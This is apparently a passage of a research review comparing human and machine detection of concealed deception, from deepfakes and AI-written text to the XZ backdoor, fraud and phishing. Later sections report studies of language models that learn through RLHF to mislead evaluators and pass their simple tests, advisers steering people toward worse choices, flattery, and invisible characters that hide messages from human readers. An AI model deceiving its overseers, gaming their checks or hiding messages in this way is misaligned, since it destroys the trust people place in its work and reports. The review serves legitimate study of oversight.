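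Many people justified their verdicts with mistaken ideas about what computers can do. Some thought a program could not produce a convincing regional accent or a speech disorder. Others took the sound of breathing or background noise as proof of a human speaker. Anyone who makes fake voices could add these features deliberately.

Across images, video and speech, detectors do best when their training suits the fakes in the test.

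| Test | People | Detectors | Detectors' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97% and 79% | Suited to this type of generator |
| Ten-second videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49% and 39% | Other collections |
| Benchmark videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74% | 61% on average | A third on the benchmark's own training set |
| Phone videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78% | 54% on average | Other, clearer videos |
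| Speech (Warren and colleagues) | 70–86%, votes of three | 74–78% on average | The same collection |

### What the experts know

The expert readers of AI text seem to have learned the habits of particular language models. They cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words such as "testament" and "crucial", and sentence structure in 36%, including the pattern "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three items. They also noticed predictable writing and quotations in which every speaker sounds alike. The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people write more grammatically than AI, although in these articles the AI text was more grammatical. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to flag many human articles.

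The five experts noticed different clues. Only one noticed the names that models give to invented people, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah. Another focused on whether quotations sounded natural. These differences help explain why the experts' combined vote was so much more accurate than the average expert's judgment.

Such knowledge can go out of date. One expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round as AI-generated. Three others who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of Claude's articles. The reader who failed in the last round had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, a rule that did no harm until o1-Pro began to write informally.

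Frequent chatbot users may learn to recognise AI-made text because they know which text the chatbot wrote, whereas people who scroll past deepfakes seldom find out which videos were fake. This would explain why Postiglione and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and people's reported familiarity with deepfakes or earlier exposure to them. The explanation is a guess, though, and the face, video and speech experiments did not recruit people with experience of making or editing such material. The experts in the text study used AI for editing, copywriting and creative writing, so their skill may come partly from working closely with prose.

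### Why confidence is a poor guide to skill

The inexperienced readers of AI text were right about half the time, yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The experts, who were right about 95% of the time in the same round, rated theirs at 4.4. In the last round, the experts gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence rating, but their majority vote was still right every time.

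Similarly, people in the video study rated how good they expected to be at detecting deepfakes before they took the test, and those ratings had practically no correlation with their scores (−0.02 on the benchmark and 0.06 on the phone videos).

Confidence in a single verdict is more useful. Postiglione and colleagues measured it on a scale from 50% (unsure) to 100% (certain). On the benchmark, people's confidence averaged 87% when they were right and 74% when they were wrong. Detectors averaged 85% and 81%, so their confidence gave little warning of an error. Weighting these averages by how often each group was right gives an overall confidence of about 84% for people and 83% for detectors, which means people were overconfident by about 10 points and detectors by about 22. The researchers report similar calibration for the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

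The face study cannot settle the matter, because its "confidence" score measures how close each student came to the right answer rather than how certain the student was. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues took each student's rating on a scale from fake to real and reversed it for the fake faces, so a student who was certain that a fake face was real received the lowest confidence score.

Testing reviewers on cases with known answers would be a better way to choose them than asking how good they are. The test would need new material whenever generators change. The expert who caught none of the evasive articles had caught 87%, 100% and 93% in the first three rounds, and would have passed a test based on those rounds.

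## When do people notice something wrong that no automated check was looking for?

In most of the tests described so far, people knew what they were looking for, such as a lie, a hidden word or an AI-made face. Outside the laboratory, someone often has to notice a problem before anybody has thought to check for it. People have done this in some important cases, usually because they knew how something should behave and had a reason to look closer. But they also overlook many rare problems, and a program written to search for a particular fault can find cases that a careful person misses.

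### Known patterns and unusual events

Some detectors compare each case with examples of known misconduct, as an antivirus program does when it searches files for code from known viruses. These detectors miss any method that nobody has recorded. Others use anomaly detection, which means they learn what ordinary cases look like and flag whatever differs. They can catch a new method, but they also flag unusual but harmless events.

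People can also learn to spot departures from what is normal. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of safe items without seeing any threats during training. They could then use that knowledge to search simulated X-ray images of bags effectively.

An anomaly detector describes each case with a few measurements, called features, and calculates how far they lie from their usual values. With a single feature x, a simple score is

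z = (x − μ)/σ

where μ is the feature's average and σ its standard deviation in past records. Suppose a supplier's invoices average $4,000 with a standard deviation of $1,500, and the detector flags any invoice more than three standard deviations above the average. The threshold is then $8,500.

Scores that combine several features can catch odd combinations of ordinary values. If a and b are the z-scores of two features with correlation ρ, one such score is

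D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

On a hypothetical server, processor use rises with the number of successful logins, with a correlation of 0.9. In one hour, processor use is 1.5 standard deviations above average while logins are 1.5 below. If the features follow bell curves, each would be at least that far from average in about 13% of hours, so neither value is unusual by itself. But the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²), which accounts for the correlation, is 45, and a combination this unusual would occur less than once in a billion hours. If both values had been 1.5 above average, D² would have been only 2.4.

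Someone who knows or guesses which features the detector uses can keep the score low. An employee who submits a false invoice for $20,000 will trigger the detector in the first example, but five false invoices for $4,000 each will score zero. If the designer adds the supplier's monthly total as a feature, the employee can spread the invoices over more months. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would flag about 2% of honest invoices, which is far too many when fraud is rare. False invoices may also look normal if the detector's training data already included the fraud. A colleague who knows that the supplier does not exist can recognize the fraud from a single invoice, even if the amount is ordinary.

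### How the XZ backdoor came to light

In 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools used in most versions of the Linux operating system, contained a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden code that lets anyone who knows about it bypass a program's normal security. It interfered with sshd, the program that handles remote logins. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the affected versions came out in late February and on March 9. The software developer Andres Freund exposed the backdoor on March 29.

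Freund was measuring the speed of some code and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle when he saw that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts it was handling failed at once because of wrong usernames. A popular version of the story says that someone noticed a slow login, but Freund corrected it the same day in a comment posted as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024).

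Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which code is using the processor. It traced the activity to liblzma, the XZ compression library, but not to a specific function, which made him suspicious. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after he had installed some updates, his automated tests of the PostgreSQL database had produced an odd warning from Valgrind, a program that looks for memory errors.

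Freund next found that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it, according to his report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). But when he started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared. The backdoor stayed inactive if it found a setting normally present when a person starts a program from a terminal. It also looked for signs of debugging tools. On Freund's older machine, a command that did not start the server took about half a second without the terminal setting and about a hundredth of a second with it.

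Freund could now compare runs with the backdoor active to runs with it inactive. He recorded the processor's path through the code in each and looked for where the paths diverged. Most of the delay came from code that searched memory for the locations of other functions. The backdoor used these locations to substitute its own code for a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key.

Freund first thought that someone had tampered with the package made by Debian, the version of Linux he was using. He then traced the problem to the XZ project's own releases, which contained a line missing from its public source code. When someone built the software, that line started a disguised script, which extracted the backdoor from two files labeled as test data. The script continued only if certain conditions were met, including that the software was being built as a Debian or similar package for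 a common type of processor. Freund thought the conditions were probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The concealment was meant to fool people who read the public code or examined the program with the usual tools, but it did not hide the extra processor time from someone who was trying to keep background activity on a machine low.

Automated tools had already detected part of the problem. The backdoor caused Valgrind errors and crashes on some systems, but people took these for ordinary bugs. The developer account that had added the malicious files then made changes to get rid of the errors, and its user discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund had seen the Valgrind errors too, but he connected them with XZ only after he noticed the processor use.

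Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences." He was running a pre-release version of Debian that already included the new XZ, when few finished versions of Linux did. He also happened to need an idle machine and to remember the earlier error. If the backdoor had searched memory faster, he might have noticed nothing. A program that compared login times before and after every update could also have detected the slowdown, but only if someone had decided in advance to check login times.

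*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) lists the XZ backdoor alongside others in the PHP programming language and in two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. It says that people found these only through a combination of manual inspection and chance.

### Automated searches for backdoors

Since the XZ case, researchers have built tools that search for backdoors directly. *Not In My Git Yard* presents one called Lily, which extends fuzzing, a common automated test that feeds a program many varied inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. Lily also watches for behavior that suggests an input has triggered a backdoor. It examines both source code changes and finished releases, which matters because part of the XZ backdoor existed only in the releases. The tests covered 13 backdoored and 432 safe changes, and 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases.

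Another approach is to examine how a project is run. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for warning signs such as contributors who gain privileges irregularly or changes that too few people review. They applied the method to 66 important Debian packages and found a range of security risks. Such signs can draw attention to a project before anybody has found bad code in it, but a badly run project does not necessarily contain a backdoor.

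*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares compiled programs, the form in which computers run software, before and after an update. The system converts the compiled code into something closer to readable source code and finds the functions that changed. A language model summarizes each of these functions and rates how sensitive its actions are, such as opening network connections or reading passwords. The model then examines the highest-rated functions and classifies the update as malicious or benign.

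The researchers tested the system on 98 ordinary updates to six open-source programs and on copies of those updates with one of three kinds of malware added. In its best setting, GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. But three-quarters of the updates were malicious, so this implies false alarms on about 4% of the ordinary ones. The system also detected the XZ backdoor, but XZ was famous by then, and the language model could have recognized it from its training data.

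Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tested AI agents on a harder task. The company planted backdoors in compiled servers and other network software, and gave the agents standard tools for analyzing such programs but no earlier version to compare against. To succeed, an agent had to identify the backdoor and say where it was.

| Model | What it examined | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
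|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (Udeshi and colleagues) | Changes between two versions | 64% | About 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort (Quesma) | One version | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Quesma) | One version | 49% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 49% on Quesma's test. Quesma describes the backdoors the model found as relatively obvious and says most models often flagged clean programs. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

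Neither experiment tested people on the same programs, so it is unclear whether an expert would have done better. The models in both were also told to look for malicious code, whereas Freund had no such instruction. A tool that could have found the XZ backdoor would have helped only if somebody had run it on XZ.

### Tips about fraud

Workplace fraud provides a much larger record of how hidden misconduct comes to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about cases they investigated in which people abused their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, and automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers gave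 many of the rest.

The figures do not compare people and software on the same cases, because only 49% of the victim organizations had a program of data monitoring and analysis. Even if every fraud that automated monitoring exposed had occurred in one of those organizations, monitoring would have been the first to expose only about 6% of their cases. Automated checks may also block some frauds before they become cases that anyone investigates.

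Monitoring seems to have benefits that the 3% figure doesn't reflect. The frauds it exposed had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. The median loss was $70,000 at organizations with data monitoring and $150,000 at those without it, though the organizations with monitoring may also have been better run in other ways.

A lack of monitoring software is not the only reason for its small share, either. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 82% of organizations used some form of data analytics against fraud, and that roughly half used each of the two most common kinds, anomaly detection and fixed rules.

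Tips may do so well partly because people often hide fraud by falsifying documents. In 39% of the cases, the perpetrators created false paper documents, and in 33% they altered genuine ones. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. False paperwork can get past an auditor or an accounting program, but colleagues, customers and suppliers often know facts that are not in the company's records, such as that the goods never arrived.

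Training employees about fraud may help less than ACFE suggests. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of employee tips came from people with training and 29% from people without it. But 67% of the victim organizations provided such training, so most tips would have come from trained employees even if training had no effect. Adjusted for this, the tip rate was only about 20% higher with training.

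### Phishing reports from employees

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails and added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages.

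In the last five months of the study, employees also made 918 reports of real phishing emails that had passed the company's automatic filter. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. The study does not report how many attacks the filter stopped, so it does not compare people with the filter on the same emails.

Individual employees were poor detectors, reporting only 9% of the simulated emails, and 32% of them clicked on at least one. But a campaign usually reaches many people, and the company needs only one of them to report it. About 6% of recipients reported the least-reported simulated email. If 100 people received such an email and acted independently, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 0.3%. Reports also came quickly, roughly a tenth of them within five minutes. An attacker who writes to a single person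 avoids this collective defense, and the simulated emails did not include attacks tailored to individuals.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, but this figure seems to include reports of the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. That leaves only about 18% that concerned phishing or other malicious email.

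A second program kept the false alarms manageable. It checked each reported email more slowly and thoroughly than the first filter, for example by following links, and flagged suspicious messages more readily. Staff made the final decision on only 689 of the 7,191 emails and overruled the program on 50. The employees therefore contributed mainly by choosing which emails deserved a closer look, after which software could recognize most of the attacks.

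### Duplicated images in research papers

A scientific paper that uses the same image to represent two different experiments contains either a mistake or a deception. In 2023, the biologist Sholto David searched the same set of papers for such images twice, first by eye and then with ImageTwin, an AI program designed to find them. *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* found inappropriate duplications in 115 of 715 papers with relevant images. David missed 41 of the 115 by eye and found them with the program's help.

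Library Learning Space's news item *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023) reports that the program found almost all of the papers David had identified and worked two to three times as fast. It puts the number he found by eye at 63, but the study's figures imply 74. By either count, he missed more than a third of the papers known to contain duplications.

The program has an advantage because it can carefully compare every pair of images in a paper, which a person is unlikely to do. A paper with 30 images has 435 possible pairs, and a duplicate may be rotated or cropped. The program was also built to detect a pattern its makers already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of who would first notice a new kind of image fraud.

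The totals do not measure the program working alone, because David always searched by eye first and his second search combined his judgment with the program's output. Nobody knows how many duplications both searches missed, either.

### Misses that nobody counts

We know about the XZ backdoor because someone found it. We can't learn much from a list of discovered backdoors about whether people find nearly all of them or one in a hundred. ACFE's fraud cases have the same limitation, since somebody eventually detected every one. The typical fraud had also gone on for a year without colleagues, auditors or software exposing it.

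Planted targets, such as the company's simulated phishing emails, do reveal how often people miss things. More controlled experiments on visual search also use planted targets, and they show that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. The miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

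People do worse when targets are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of targets from kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% from kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A player might therefore do well overall while missing most examples of an unusual threat.

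Part of the effect is that people adopt a stricter threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets become rare, people find fewer of them, but also give fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer objects in each image, so they may never see the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, also describes a stricter threshold and a tendency to stop searching sooner.

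Professional searchers also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

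Attention also declines over long watches. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments disappear quickly, whereas a radiologist can keep looking at an image. A reviewer reading stored records can also go back over a case, but someone watching live activity may get only one chance.

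In the phishing study, reports did not decline over the 15 months. But the employees were reading their email anyway and did not have to watch for attacks for hours at a stretch. The simulated emails also regularly gave them something to report, and those who were told that a report was correct went on to report more. Reports might have fallen if the company had relied on real attacks alone and given no feedback.

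## What explains the human advantage, and when does it disappear?

People have mostly outperformed machine detectors at catching concealment that was designed to fool machines or that differed from anything in the detectors' training data. They lose this advantage when the concealer tries to fool people instead, when people cannot perceive the evidence, or when a detector has trained on the same kind of concealment. Five explanations each fit part of these results, and they lead to different predictions.

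| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Targeting: the concealer tuned the concealment against a machine, and it does not carry over to people | People lose their lead when the concealer tunes it against them |
| Different features: the machine relies on patterns that people do not use | The machine also fails when ordinary changes disturb those patterns, with no concealer involved |
| Scale and knowledge: people view things at several scales and check them against what they know of the world | The lead shrinks when people get only a glance, or when the machine gets the view it was missing |
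| Freedom to investigate: people can ask, look again and change the question | People who must judge from a fixed record lose their lead |
| Selection: researchers study attacks that already beat machines, or test weak detectors | The lead shrinks on cases chosen without regard to the machine's errors, and against the best detectors |

### Targeting and different features

Kleinberg and colleagues found that when a language model rewrote invented stories to fool either people or a classifier, people and the classifier each failed only on the stories meant to fool them. Targeting one or the other would produce this result, but it can favor people only if the machine relies on features they do not use. Otherwise, the same rewrite would fool both. A difference in features can also explain why people do better when nobody has tried to fool a machine, which targeting cannot. In two such cases,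 detectors did badly on deepfakes of home phone videos, and a network failed on outlines drawn in a new color.

Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential account of such features in 2019. Suppose a network must tell dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1), and a feature f turns each picture x into a number. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if y · f(x + δ) is still positive on average after an attacker has chosen the most harmful change δ within some limit. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might average +0.5 in dogs and −0.5 in cats. If the attacker can shift it by 2, its average in pictures of dogs falls to −1.5, which strongly indicates "cat". An ear shape that averages +3 in dogs and −3 in cats remains reliable if the attacker can shift it by only 0.2.

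To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then relabeled each picture with the network's incorrect label. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on them still classified ordinary photographs well above chance, so it must have learned from patterns that people do not notice.

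Text classifiers have a similar weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experiment on film reviews in which substituting rarer synonyms, such as "tremendous" for "wonderful", cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 40.8%. Such a swap would change few readers' minds about whether a review was favorable.

Researchers still disagree about why networks have this weakness. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. The features then overlap in ways an attacker can exploit. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the one based on non-robust features. Adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust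 features, so it has fewer features to represent. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network stopped using exactly those.

A shortcut is a different kind of unreliable feature. It works on data like the training set but fails on data from elsewhere, and people may be able to see it. Geirhos and colleagues called this problem shortcut learning in 2020. The word-count classifier in the rewriting experiment probably relied on shortcuts, since its ten most important terms included "month ago", "week ago" and "last". These terms may separate remembered stories from imagined ones in a collection where everyone described an event from the past six months, but there is little reason to expect them to expose a false insurance claim. An attacker can exploit a shortcut, but any change in the data may also break it.

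If non-robust features were the whole difference between people and networks, adversarial training should make the two agree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained networks. They took the networks in pairs and searched for images that one would confidently call, say, a lion and the other a garbage truck. An image generator supplied the candidates so that they would look like objects instead of static. The search minimized

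−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁(A) is the probability that one network gives to label A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the other gives to label B. This sum is close to zero only when both networks are confident in their conflicting answers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 images.

On images built against it, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores are weak evidence against them because the four scores had to average about 50%. The two networks shown each image always disagreed, and people had to choose one of the two labels, so exactly one network agreed with each choice. The results do show that no network was noticeably closer to people than the others, and that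 people largely agreed with one another.

A better test comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. That gap is 14 points, compared with about 31 for the networks under attack. This suggests that being targeted accounts for more than half of the larger gap. The share may be higher, because the 17 networks were trained similarly to the targeted ones and the attack may have partly worked on them too. But some of the remaining 14 points probably reflects a real difference in how people and robust networks see. The images have no correct label, so the scores measure only agreement.

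### Other views and further questions

The best evidence that people benefit from viewing things at several scales comes from words hidden in pictures, because models could read most of them once researchers shrank or blurred the pictures. Scale has no obvious connection to detecting lies or AI-written prose, where knowledge may matter instead. Familiarity may also explain why people beat detectors of fake speech only on celebrities' voices, though those fakes may have been easier to recognize.

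If people need time to combine several views, they should lose their advantage when they get only a brief glance. They did in one experiment with adversarial images, where the attack clearly influenced quick answers but not slow ones. But looking longer hardly helped with misleading images built with robust networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that people may misjudge such images even with extra time. Extra time probably helps when the original object is still recognizable, but not when the attacker has changed the features that people rely on.

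Lie detection offers the clearest test of whether the freedom to investigate helps people catch deception. People who only watch or read a statement barely beat guessing, while trained interviewers who held back evidence were usually right. The speakers and settings differed, but the interviewers also had a way to make a liar contradict a known fact, which the other judges lacked.

A program could also ask a question, run a test or request another photograph, but most of the detectors in these comparisons received one fixed input and returned one verdict. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from how the comparisons were designed.

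People also have to use the freedom well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or found evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it. The engineer who discovered the XZ backdoor had the same freedom, but also knew how much processor time a failed login should take.

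### How much of the lead is selection?

Selecting test cases that one detector got wrong can make another detector look much better, even when the two are equally accurate overall. Suppose a person and a program each judge 80% of cases correctly, and their errors are independent. On the cases the program got wrong, the person scores 80% and the program scores zero. Selecting the cases the person got wrong would reverse the scores.

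Several of the largest human leads come from tests that were chosen or designed around known weaknesses of software, such as the hidden-word pictures and the moving-dot videos. Comparing people with a weak detector can also widen their lead. The panel of expert readers far outdid Fast-DetectGPT on AI-written articles meant to evade detection, but barely beat the best commercial program.

Selection cannot explain every case. The Go program that lost to the surrounded-ring trap was far stronger than any human player, and the hidden words defeated several of the leading models of the time. An average over selected cases is also relevant to security, because attackers select too. Someone who tries 50 versions of a message and sends the one that gets through has made the same kind of choice as the researcher. Unlike the researcher, though, an attacker who expects a human reviewer will choose a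 version that also gets past the reviewer.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Training a language model on human approval can teach it to conceal errors from people, even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict those ratings. The language model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings, so a wrong answer that looks right can be rewarded as much as a right one.

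In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, a model wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether a model had undergone the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows their miss rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong answer, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

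| Task and source of reward | Misses before training | Misses after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

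Evaluators approved more answers, although they were barely more likely to be correct. The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained to program wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first.

The programming result weakens the idea that freedom to investigate protects people. The students could write their own tests and run the programs, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540). Wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before the model was trained, but afterward they could pass all three to five tests the student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem.

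Wen and colleagues trained the programming model without human evaluators. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The verdicts from these tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, while people's verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. Images that mislead people were also made using a stand-in for people, a robust network. A concealer can apparently fool people without access to them by using a machine that makes similar mistakes.

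Probes, one kind of machine detector, also failed. A probe is a small program that reads a network's internal activity and tries to infer, for example, whether the network is producing something false. An earlier probe had an AUC of 0.993 at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but a similar probe did little better than guessing on code from Wen and colleagues' model. Running the full set of tests, 34 per problem on average, would have been slower but would have worked, because those tests defined whether a program was correct.

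A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 during training, so 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passages at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

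Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot users' preferences, with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. In this rerun, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The original human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a signal with weaknesses like their own. It is much less certain that a competent developer would use such a signal. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the cutoff shortened only about a third of the problems. But the model's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code the students found hard to read.

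### Newer evidence on misleading people

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed support to the idea that optimizing for people's reactions makes models less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression.

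In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 models changed the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

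The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded people mainly by making many claims, and accuracy fell as the number rose. This is a weaker finding than evidence that models learned to hide errors, because a reader with time to check could have caught the false claims.

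Training a model directly on what persuades people does not always help, either. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 people texts on ten political issues. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing, then on persuasive arguments. The second step increased the model's effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further step, which trained the model to prefer arguments that had moved people over arguments that had not, made no significant difference.

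People sometimes notice when a model has learned to please them. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had become too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). But flattery is easier to see than a subtle error in a program.

People do worse when a model has a hidden goal. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to buy, with an AI adviser. In some conversations, the researchers had told the adviser to steer the person toward a worse choice. People made that choice 65.4% of the time, though some might have made it anyway. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites similar tests by Google DeepMind, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

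### Signals that people cannot perceive

People cannot catch some concealed behavior because they cannot see or hear it. For example, some of the characters computers use to store text are invisible, and someone can hide a message made of them inside an ordinary sentence. A reader sees only the sentence, while a program that processes the stored characters, such as a language model, may receive both. Text in the same color as its background and sounds too high for human hearing have a similar effect.

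Images have even more room for hidden data. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million numbers. Changing only the last binary digit of each number moves it by at most one brightness level out of 256, a difference people cannot see. Those digits can store 3 million bits, or about 375,000 letters, enough for a short novel.

More time, experience or knowledge of the world does not help a person see signals that are invisible to people, such as invisible characters in a document. A simple program can list every one of these characters. The main difficulty is false alarms, because some writing systems and emoji use invisible characters for legitimate reasons. The statistical traces that help programs recognize AI-made faces may be another example of signals people cannot see, although nobody put them there to communicate.

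Invisible text reverses the usual roles because, unlike adversarial images, which still show people everything they need, it can be read by a program but not seen by a person. Someone who suspects hidden text can still find it with the right tool.

### What happens after a detector retrains

Retraining can remove most of the human lead when the concealment stays the same. After training on examples, one model read words hidden in scenes nearly as well as people did, and KataGo learned to beat the original version of its attacker. The main exception is that a small amount of training did not help with moving dots.

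Concealers do much better when they can respond to the retraining. New attackers beat each retrained Go program, and image classifiers remain vulnerable after more than a decade of work. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained to resist changes of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under attack, the networks labeled 26% to 64% of the images correctly. On unaltered photographs, their accuracy was 50% to 84%, below a reference score of about 94%. Retraining a detector to resist attacks may therefore cause more errors on ordinary cases.

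Good results against a known attack can also be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test of 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across these attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing. It also reports that when researchers retested more than 50 defended networks with a stronger set of attacks, most were over 10 points less robust than their developers had believed.

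People have never faced a test comparable to the ones used on machine detectors, because nobody can calculate an attack on a brain directly. Their apparent resistance to attack may be partly real and partly a result of how hard it is to search for human weaknesses. Models that imitate people more closely would make that search easier.

Adversarial training may itself produce such stand-ins. Once a network stops relying on features that people cannot see, an attacker has to change features that people do use. Bartoldson and colleagues found this with the images that fooled their best network. The three people who labeled them each did at least 21 points worse than on the unaltered versions, although the attack was aimed at the network. Retraining can thus narrow the human lead both by improving the machine and by making the remaining attacks more likely to fool people.

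### Fooling people and machines at once

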